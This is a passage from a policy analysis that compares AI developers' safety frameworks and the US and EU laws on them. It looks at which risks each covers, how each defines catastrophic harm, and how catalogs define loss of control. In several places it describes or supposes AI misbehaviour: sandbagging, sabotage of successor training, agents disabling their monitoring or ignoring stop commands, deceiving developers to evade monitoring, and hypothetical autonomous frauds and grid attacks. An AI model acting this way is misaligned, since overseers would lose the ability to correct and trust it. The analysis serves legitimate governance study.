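| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | CBRN; offensive cyberoperations; advanced autonomy, including AI R&D |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; automated AI R&D |
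| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, July 2025 | Cyber offense; biological threats; persuasion and manipulation; loss of control |

Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic put five versions into effect between February and July 2026, so the rows dated 2025 may be out of date. OpenAI's row is more likely than most to be current, because when OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal obligations in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

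Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, all but Cohere's cover biological weapons, usually together with chemical or other weapons. All but Naver's cover cyberattacks, if Cohere's entry on malware counts. METR names automated AI research as one of the three most common threat models, but only half of the policies include it.

Bengio and colleagues similarly found that most frameworks cover CBRN, cyber and autonomous behavior. The frameworks agree more on CBRN and cyber than on autonomous behavior, which could refer to automated research at Amazon, loss of control at xAI or self-replication at Magic. Each of these would need a different test.

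### What "tracked" can mean

Saying that a company "tracks" a risk can mean that it names the risk in its policy, evaluates its models for it, or commits to act once a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI reserves the term "Tracked Category" for risks with thresholds. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* also introduced research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. These include autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

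All twelve companies in METR's comparison describe safeguards for the models they release, but three of them (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) set no capability thresholds. Only seven commit to evaluations that try to bring out everything a model can do. A company that tests for a risk without trying to do this can underestimate it.

A risk can lose its threshold and still remain in the policy. In 2023 Anthropic had a threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. In October 2024 the company changed it to a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would evaluate it further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would no longer have to apply them automatically. Anthropic had decided that the level of replication it first had in mind didn't justify those safeguards. Comparing only the risks named in the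 two versions would not reveal the change.

Thresholds also differ in what they trigger. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in a category, and during development if the capability is "Critical". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 version, notes that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. The update also relaxed OpenAI's earlier rule, reported by Fortune (2025), against releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

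Anthropic's thresholds vary even more in what they commit the company to do. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintain specific protections, including filters that block dangerous exchanges and controls against theft of the model. For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, it commits to publish an account of its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk. It recommends that the whole industry go further and make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

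### Cyber risk at Anthropic

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund report that the company removed references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear risks. The policy doesn't explain why, but Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

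They add in a footnote that cyber had never been a formal category. The old policy listed it as a capability under "active assessment". METR's comparison includes "Cyber Operations" among the threat models covered by version 2.2. The two accounts are compatible because the old policy called for evaluating cyber capabilities but set no threshold for them. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, has no cyber threshold either.

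Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports cyber results in a chapter separate from the evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy. In one test, the company gave the model known Firefox crashes and asked it to turn them into working attacks, with the browser's outer defenses removed. The model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5, an earlier model.

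Anthropic sets its cyber thresholds in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework has two cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known techniques but needs people to complete a large operation. For example, a gang that used a model to attack a hospital but directed the work itself would be getting Tier 1 help. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and said the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

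These tiers inform the safeguards that Anthropic develops before a broad release, but the company added more safeguards without waiting for Tier 2. In most of its products, an older model answers when filters flag a cyber request to Fable 5.1, the version for the general public.

It may not matter much which document contains the threshold. The threshold could even have more force in the compliance framework, because California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, while the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. Anthropic also seems to take cyber risk seriously. In June 2026 it proposed a law that would require frontier developers to test for four categories of catastrophic risk, including offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026).

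But a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy comes with a reporting requirement that the cyber tiers lack. Anthropic has to cover each of those threat models in a regular Risk Report, where it also judges whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It left cyber out of the core threat models in its August 2026 report. Zvi Mowshowitz called the omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyber is not catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks that in practice the company needs to deal with it.

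Mowshowitz has a point, because evidence about hacking affected the report anyway. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The report therefore covered hacking skill under misalignment when a model used it improperly, but had no separate heading for the same skill when a criminal directs the model.

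On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended. The case shows that a concern about hacking can delay a release when the company's policy has no cyber threshold. The policy may still have covered the risk, however, because hacking by a model on its own initiative could fall under the misalignment threshold.

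### Additions and removals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ on whether to track manipulation. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion, saying it would handle the risk by other means, such as its usage rules. Fortune reported that the update as a whole divided safety experts, some of whom welcomed its clearer categories. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies had access to much the same public research, so they probably disagreed about what counts as severe or about what a threshold could usefully measure.

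Developers increasingly track automated AI research as a risk category. Anthropic added a threshold for it in October 2024, because AI that speeds up its own development could outpace people's ability to evaluate new risks. OpenAI replaced its model autonomy category with AI self-improvement in its 2025 update. A company can write such a threshold without identifying an attacker or a victim, because the danger is that every other risk on the list could arrive sooner.

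This threshold has been difficult to define, and Anthropic revised it in both April and July 2026. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools contribute a great deal but overall progress stays constant or slows because other sources of progress are weakening.

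Developers are also paying more attention to risks from a model's own behavior. Google DeepMind has capability levels for misalignment. Anthropic added "high-stakes sabotage" in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, for cases such as a model manipulating its successors' training.

The lists seem to agree most on CBRN, but some companies have narrowed the category. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI made them a research category. Meta covers only chemical and biological weapons, and G42 only biological ones. Calling all of these "CBRN" would imply that several developers have thresholds they don't have.

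### The EU's four specified risks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a way to meet those duties. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security must assess four specified risks:

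- **CBRN:** help with attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model
- **Cyber offence:** help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They use evidence about their model and similar ones to consider how it could affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decide which of these possible effects are systemic risks. For each systemic risk, they write scenarios, which resemble threat models, and define risk tiers. The Code, as quoted by METR, requires these tiers to be measurable, to be defined in terms of capabilities, and to include at least one that the model has not reached.

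The Code therefore requires developers to name, evaluate and set a threshold for each of the four risks. Developers have more discretion over other risks, because they can go through the process and conclude that none qualifies.

The Code has probably already changed what Anthropic tracks. In a December 2025 post about the California law, Anthropic introduced a compliance framework that it said covered cyber offense, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control. By September 2026 it also had a tiered threshold for harmful manipulation. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the Tier 2 range on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed too easy for its scores to distinguish between strong models. Manipulation is on the Code's list but not in the Responsible Scaling Policy or California's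 definition of catastrophic risk, so the Code is the most likely reason for the threshold.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that skips the manipulation risk category now risks an investigation, whereas before August it would mainly have faced criticism.

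Signing is still voluntary. Meta declined, but the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies to it anyway, so it has to satisfy the Commission another way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the four risks.

### Why the lists look alike

The companies' agreement on weapons and hacking would be good evidence that these are the right priorities if each of the twelve had reached it through its own study of AI's dangers. Severity explains part of the agreement, since the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues were also very worried about cyberattacks and weapons. But those experts rated concentrated power and competitive dynamics about as highly, and none of the twelve policies has a category for either.

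Besides severity, developers probably considered whether they could test a model for a risk. A developer can measure whether a model finds software flaws, but has no comparable test of whether it will help one company or government dominate the others, because that depends on who has the model and what everyone else has.

The order of events is also evidence against developers having reached their risk categories independently. In July 2023, before any company had published a framework, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models. The risks they agreed to examine included biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias and discrimination. Anthropic published the first framework that September. The general catalogs can't have been the source of the early frameworks, because the MIT repository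 and the NIST profile both appeared in 2024.

Williams and Freund say that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and similarities in wording support this. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for a model that helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" make CBRN weapons, and gave an undergraduate science degree as an example. OpenAI refers to novices with "a basic relevant technical background", and Microsoft to a medium-skilled actor with a "STEM education". The three companies could have arrived at this concern independently, but they would then have been less likely to describe these people so similarly.

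The companies also had advisers in common. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, has compared them since 2024, and tests models for Anthropic. Several developers also work together through the Frontier Model Forum. This influence is difficult to separate from imitation, because an adviser who has seen one company's policy can suggest its categories to another.

So many frameworks exist because companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks. Sixteen companies signed the commitments at first and four joined later, and nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison came out after the summit. The commitments did not specify which severe risks to cover, so a company that needed a framework quickly had good reason to look at those already published.

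AI companies were already tracking similar risk categories before laws addressed them. According to Williams and Freund, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Now that legislators have adopted similar categories, companies have legal reasons to keep them. Legal requirements also led to some recent changes, such as Anthropic's threshold for manipulation.

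So the twelve policies represent far fewer than twelve independent judgments. The shared categories may still be right, and those on biological weapons and cyberattacks have support from outside the companies. But a new developer that adopts the usual list adds little evidence that the list is complete.

### Rights and social harms

Seven companies committed to the White House that they would examine bias and discrimination as well as weapons. Most of their later frameworks cover weapons but not discrimination. Critics can argue that a standard list of catastrophic risks has pushed aside existing harms to people's rights, and that the list affects which teams a company funds and which test results can stop a release.

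METR's comparison gives this objection some support. Only Cohere and NVIDIA list unlawful discrimination, and neither has capability thresholds. Therefore, none of the twelve companies commits in its framework to act when a model reaches a set level of discriminatory behavior. Most of the frameworks also have no entry for privacy, lost jobs or environmental damage.

Developers can reply that these frameworks are only for catastrophic risk. Anthropic says in its policy that other risks matter too, and that it addresses them through its usage policy and research on societal impacts. Its system card for Mythos 5.1 includes tests for political bias, social bias, child safety, self-harm and election integrity. On this view, it is unreasonable to criticize a framework about pandemics for not covering biased hiring.

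This is a good answer to the criticism that developers ignore such harms, but a weaker one to the criticism that they give them lower priority. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models when given only a single message. It released the model anyway, after finding that safety instructions in its own app improved the results. That decision may have been reasonable, but the Responsible Scaling Policy sets no level of bias or bad advice at which Anthropic would have had to justify it, as it does for chemical weapons.

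The reply also depends on developers being able to separate catastrophic risks from social ones, and their own lists suggest they can't. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in the same year that Google DeepMind added manipulation. Anthropic's reasons for tracking automated research include "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", which is close to the concentration of power that experts ranked highly. The EU's Code addresses the problem more directly by requiring signatories to consider fundamental rights and society as a whole before they decide that a risk is not systemic.

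## What counts as "severe" or "catastrophic" harm

Developers mostly limit their safety frameworks to catastrophic risk, but published definitions of catastrophe differ widely. California's law on frontier AI sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, while OpenAI's policy sets it at thousands. The labels don't indicate which threshold is higher, since OpenAI calls its level "severe" and California calls its much lower one "catastrophic".

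### One definition in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to great harm in a single incident. The harm must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The model must also do one of the following:

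- give expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Suppose the ransomware attack on the hospital killed 60 patients. The definition covers the attack if an AI agent ran it alone, but on the natural reading it doesn't if a gang chose the target and directed the model at each step, because people were then overseeing the model.

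SB 53 also excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). Property can be intangible, so stolen cryptocurrency could count, but a fall in share value doesn't. A hack whose only effect was to cut a company's market value by $50 billion would therefore not count as property damage.

New York and Illinois have copied California's definition almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote the state's RAISE Act with the same figures, the same three kinds of conduct and the same exclusion for share values. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes that text as final. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that adds yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General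 Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's figures, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027.

The fact that three states use the same number doesn't show that it is well founded. SB 53's legislative findings include no reason for either figure. An earlier version of the bill, summarized in a California State Assembly analysis, had a cutoff of more than 100 people. Legislators halved that cutoff but kept the $1 billion figure, which raised the implied dollar equivalent per person from $10 million to $20 million, though they probably never thought of the figures as a ratio.

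The figures will also be slow to change. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The dollar cutoff isn't adjusted for inflation, so it will gradually fall in real terms.

### OpenAI's two cutoffs

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It says its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

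A risk must meet other criteria before OpenAI tracks it. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have achieved it at the same scale and cost with tools from around 2021. The harm must also be immediate, or inevitable because there is no feasible remedy, so a slow harm that people can repair doesn't qualify, however large it grows.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The company warns there that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Unlike California's threshold, this one leaves out serious injuries, so an accident that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would meet California's but not this one. The difference may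 not matter legally, since OpenAI separately says the document covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them.

### Definitions in words

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" at the point where a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of "severe harm". Version 3.0 also used the phrase "severe scale" for the additional harm it expected at some of these levels. Neither phrase is tied to a number, so readers could disagree about whether 60 deaths qualify. Google DeepMind (2025) says it addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". In April 2026, it added a second kind of threshold, the tracked capability level.

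The EU's AI Act has two relevant definitions, also without figures. A systemic risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The threshold for a serious incident is far lower. An incident qualifies if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

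The table includes the survey by Saeri and colleagues, which had its own definition of catastrophe.

| Definition | People | Money | Period | Rights or institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (three state laws) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | One incident | No |
| Severe harm (OpenAI) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Not stated | No |
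| Systemic risk (OpenAI's legal framework) | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or losses | One incident | Yes, through its manipulation category |
| Systemic risk (AI Act) | No figure | No figure | Not stated | Yes |
| Serious incident (AI Act) | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property | One incident | Yes |
| Catastrophic harm (expert survey) | More than a million dead | More than $100 billion | Five years | Yes |

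The definitions also differ on how much of the harm AI has to cause. "Directly or indirectly" is broad, and "materially contribute" is stricter, though SB 53 doesn't define it. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at around 2021, while California's changes as more information becomes public. If somebody posts a dangerous laboratory protocol on a public website in 2027, a model that repeats it would no longer meet California's definition. It could still meet OpenAI's, because the protocol wasn't available in 2021.

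OpenAI considers whether harm is reversible when it chooses what to track, and the EU does so when critical infrastructure fails. The state laws do not consider reversibility, so they treat $1 billion in damage to buildings that owners can replace in a year the same as $1 billion in damage to irreplaceable archives.

### Three invented events

Each of these events involves a frontier model and happens where the relevant law applies.

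An AI agent, acting alone, attacks a regional power network in winter and causes a blackout. Sixty people die, and the property damage comes to $2 billion.

In one hypothetical case, AI agents acting without supervision commit 20,000 frauds over three years. Each fraud takes about $10 million, a large sum but far below a billion-dollar cutoff, and together they take $200 billion.

In one hypothetical case, fabricated recordings circulate through several election campaigns until most voters in a country no longer believe any result. Nobody dies, but trust still hasn't recovered ten years later.

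| Definition | Blackout | Frauds | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (three state laws) | Yes | No, unless the frauds count as one incident | No |
| Severe harm (OpenAI) | No | Yes, by amount | No |
| Systemic risk (OpenAI's legal framework) | Yes | Not by its figures | Yes, by category |
| "Severe" (Google DeepMind) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Systemic risk (AI Act) | Probably | Probably | Probably |
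| Serious incident (AI Act) | Yes | Possibly, one fraud at a time | Only if someone breached rules on fundamental rights |
| Catastrophic harm (expert survey) | No | Yes | Possibly |

California's and OpenAI's definitions conflict on both the blackout and the frauds. The frauds cost 100 times as much as the blackout, and SB 53 lists "theft by false pretense" among its crimes, but no single fraud comes near $1 billion. SB 53 doesn't define "single incident". California's attorney general could argue that one agent running one scheme is one incident however many victims it has, and a developer would surely argue that each fraud is a separate incident.

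The frauds may not meet OpenAI's definition, because fraud moves money from victims to thieves and an economist might count only part of that as economic damage. Even if the full $200 billion counts, OpenAI would probably not track the risk, because the losses build up over three years, which gives banks and police time to respond.

Election interference counts as a systemic harm under OpenAI's legal framework, which lists it under harmful manipulation. But OpenAI calls its approach to that category exploratory and has not set risk tiers for it, as it has for the framework's other three categories. The company expects monitoring after release to work better for this category than testing beforehand. A developer can thus recognize a harm as systemic without defining a level of it that would stop a release.

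Only the AI Act's definition of systemic risk plausibly covers all three events, because it sets no numerical thresholds. The lack of thresholds also gives a developer plenty of room to argue that a given event doesn't qualify.

### Rating incidents one at a time

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* rates harm that has already happened. It is part of a tracker based on reports from the AI Incident Database. A language-model pipeline, built and run by the company Arcola AI, uses the reports on each incident to rate harm in 13 categories, each on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic.

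Ten of the categories, including physical harm, property damage, financial loss and harm to human rights, come from an earlier taxonomy by CSET. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each category has its own rating, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a death. The blackout could rate high for physical harm and property damage but negligible for epistemic harm, with no overall score to hide the difference.

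MIT reports that the pipeline agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, which is reassuring only if experts agree well. "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a low rating may reflect a news story with little detail.

MIT acknowledges that the scale misses diffuse harms, such as labor displacement. If victims reported every one of the frauds, the tracker would hold 20,000 entries, each rated for a loss of about $10 million. A user couldn't add the ratings together to find the $200 billion total, because levels on a scale aren't amounts. Most of the frauds would never reach the database, since reporting is voluntary. The scale also misses the harm in the elections, despite having a category for epistemic harm, because no single recording destroyed the voters' trust. A tracker could capture some of these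 harms by recording estimated dollars and deaths for each incident and publishing yearly totals, though this would help more with the frauds than with the elections.

### Should everyone use one scale?

An unsigned US proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would have the federal government set hazard levels for AI and require safeguards at each one. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would write the levels within six months and test them against real incidents. Federal examiners based inside the leading AI companies would check the safeguards. The proposal argues that developers now write their own standards with almost no oversight. Without a common scale, regulators can't set requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts can't easily decide who is liable.

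OpenAI's two cutoffs support the complaint. A reader who learns that a model poses no risk of "severe harm" could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it poses no "catastrophic" risk under California law.

The proposal is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels. Both grade hazards rather than the resulting harm. A biosafety level specifies the containment a pathogen needs, so a laboratory can follow it without forecasting how many people an escape would kill. An AI hazard level could similarly attach safeguards to a capability. Two developers with equally capable models would then need the same protections, even if they defined "severe" differently.

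The analogy is weaker when officials have to assign the levels. A laboratory usually knows which pathogens it holds, but a developer has to discover what a new model can do, and may underestimate it. Officials would also have to decide how much damage separates one level from the next, which brings back the disagreement over whether the threshold should be 50 deaths or thousands. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they would include the blackout but exclude the elections and probably the frauds.

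The three states already agree on the meaning of "catastrophic", although supporters of federal rules often object to a patchwork of state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that became law were modest ones that mirror what companies already do, and suggests that these experiments could guide Congress. Definitions differ more between those states, the EU and the companies' own policies. METR (2025) offers companies a template framework that draws on both the EU's Code and SB 53, but warns that it may not fully comply with them.

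The case against a single cutoff is that laws use severity for different purposes. SB 53 alone sets several thresholds. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines using the figure of 50 people. But developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that injures one person. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without injuring anyone, if it does so outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The chapter that protects whistleblowers uses a wider definition, which includes the theft of a model even if it leads only to property damage.

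These differences make sense given the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. A state that required reports only after 50 deaths would learn very little until a disaster had happened. But halting a model's release over any risk of one injury would halt nearly every release. The EU separates serious incidents from systemic risks in much the same way.

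This is a good argument for several cutoffs, but not against a common way of measuring. Weather services report wind speed in standard units, and a port and a school can still close at different speeds. A developer could likewise describe each scenario by its deaths, serious injuries, financial losses, time period, and effects on rights and institutions, along with the part AI played and whether people could reverse the damage. Readers could then apply California's cutoff or OpenAI's. The method would work well for the blackout and acceptably for the frauds. For the elections, it would have to rely on rough levels like MIT's, because there is no agreed unit for lost trust.

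Even developers who share a cutoff can reach different conclusions about the same model. Jackson and colleagues note that SB 53 and the AI Act largely don't define how to assess risk, and that experts disagree about which current methods are best. SB 53 requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no probability threshold, so one company could treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths as material while another dismisses it.

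## How catalogs define and divide loss of control

The EU's Code of Practice, US state laws and some developers' policies all cover loss of control, but catalogs define it differently. Depending on the catalog, the danger is that an AI system has the wrong goals, that it has dangerous skills, that people can no longer stop it, or that people have handed over too many decisions to it. Two developers who agree on how many deaths make a catastrophe may therefore still disagree about whether anyone had lost control of the AI system involved.

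In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for the research organization Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. They also looked at other industries, where the phrase has even more meanings. In aviation it can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, which a pilot may be able to correct. In the nuclear industry it can refer to a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source, and in defense to an enemy taking over a weapon. These uses differ on whether the loss has to be permanent and whether control counts as lost when someone else has it.

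### What each definition depends on

The EU's definition comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers systemic risks. The table compares it with Bengio and colleagues' definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and with three subdomains of the MIT taxonomy.

| Catalog and entry | Definition, in short | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
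| EU Code: loss of control | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Whether people can intervene |
| International AI Safety Report: loss of control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Whether people can recover control |
| MIT 7.1: AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | AI acts against ethical standards or the goals of its designers or users | The AI's goals |
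| MIT 7.2: AI possessing dangerous capabilities | AI has skills, such as deception or hacking, that increase its potential to cause mass harm | The AI's capabilities |
| MIT 5.2: loss of human agency and autonomy | People delegate key decisions to AI, or AI makes decisions that diminish human control | A handover of decisions |

The Code separates the possible sources of a loss of control from the loss itself. An appendix lists capabilities (such as evading human oversight), propensities (such as resisting changes to its goals) and affordances (such as access to tools) under different headings. A tester can therefore report that a model is good at evading oversight without claiming that anyone has lost control of it. The Code also says irreversibility can contribute to a systemic risk but isn't essential to one, so a loss of control that people later reverse can still count.

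Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more strictly. The 2025 edition of their report required "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether an event would count if recovery were very difficult and costly. The 2026 edition, to which Stix contributed, makes clear that it would. An event still doesn't count if recovery is quick and inexpensive.

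The MIT taxonomy has no subdomain called "loss of control", although Slattery and colleagues use the phrase in their introduction as an example of what their domains cover. A reader who wants everything on the subject has to combine at least three subdomains. The result will include unrelated material, because the subdomain on dangerous capabilities includes skills that only criminals misuse.

Developers' categories vary just as much. xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory use the phrase "loss of control", Microsoft and OpenAI name capabilities, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to misalignment. A category named for misalignment, which suggests a problem with a model's goals, can also include capability tests. Stix and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework commits the company to assess capabilities that a model could use to "undermine human control".

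NIST's generative AI profile has no entry for loss of control, most likely because NIST had a rule against including speculative risks. Its entry on human-AI configuration does cover part of MIT's subdomain on human agency. Excluding the rest would be harder to justify today, because the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of evidence the rule required.

### Active and passive, sudden and gradual

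Bengio and colleagues distinguish active from passive loss of control. In active cases, an AI system undermines people's control, for example by disabling the software that monitors it. In passive cases, people come to depend on AI for decisions or other important functions until they no longer have real control, even though no system has resisted them. Their report's chapter on loss of control covers only active cases, which the report classifies as malfunctions. The report discusses some similar passive scenarios under risks to human autonomy, which it classifies as systemic risks.

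Whether loss of control is active or passive doesn't determine how fast it happens. An AI agent could weaken its monitoring a little each month for a year, which would be active but gradual. A hospital could depend on its triage software for years and discover this suddenly when the supplier goes bankrupt. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", because people may not be able to say when they lost it. Speed is therefore a poor basis for a catalog's categories, since an analyst might not know which category applied until the end.

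### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues grade events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI system from taking further unintended actions and stopping the harmful process it has already started. For example, switching off an agent that has caused a blackout stops the agent but doesn't restore power.

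| Degree | Criteria | Boundary | Scenarios found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience; relatively easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in economic damage | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering; difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | Between $1.4 billion and existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximum severity and permanent, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

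Only the Bounded and Strict degrees count as loss of control in this scheme. The name "Deviation" is meant to keep lesser events out.

The researchers read 130 works, identified 40 descriptions of events that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 scenarios concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Their lower boundary of about $1.4 billion is the inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. The least costly of the 12 scenarios would cause about $30 billion in damage, so any boundary below that would have sorted them the same way. The $1.4 billion boundary is a convenient reference point for US officials, but the literature on AI doesn't support it over, say, $10 billion.

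A bigger problem with the measurement is that Stix and colleagues plot severity and persistence on separate axes from 0 to 100 but calculate both from the same dollar estimate, so every scenario's two scores are identical. The score is 100 × log(dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion), which puts the $1.4 billion boundary at 62 and the least costly scenario at 71. The researchers say severity and persistence are roughly equivalent for these 12 cases, and they invite others to find better measures. But the scheme cannot represent an agent that does little damage but takes weeks to stop, or one that does enormous damage in a minute and then stops when told.

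Stix and colleagues also infer from the scenarios that people don't use "loss of control" for small events. The scenarios are weak evidence for this, because most of the reviewed works never used the phrase, and writers who set out to describe future disasters are likely to describe large ones.

### An ignored command, a dependent hospital and a stolen model

*The Missing Boundary* (2026), a study of autonomous AI agents, defines loss of control without a minimum level of damage. An agent is out of control if it takes an action its operator has not authorized, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Forbidden thoughts, unsafe intentions and blocked attempts don't count, and it doesn't matter how quickly the operator recovers.

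The table applies this definition and the others to four cases. In the first, an agent ignores a single stop command and its operator shuts it down a minute later. In the second, a hospital can no longer treat patients without its AI system. In the third, criminals steal a model and run it on their own computers. The fourth is the break-in at Hugging Face.

| Definition | Ignored command | Dependent hospital | Stolen model | Hugging Face |
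|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Literally, yes; as a systemic risk, no | Probably not | Unclear | Literally, yes; as a systemic risk, doubtful |
| International AI Safety Report | No | No, because it is passive | No | No |
| MIT 7.1 (conflicting goals) | Yes, if the agent acted against its user's goals | No | Not if the model obeys the thieves | Yes |
| MIT 7.2 (dangerous capabilities) | No | No | Yes, if the model could help cause mass harm | Yes |
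| MIT 5.2 (loss of human agency) | No | Yes | No | No |
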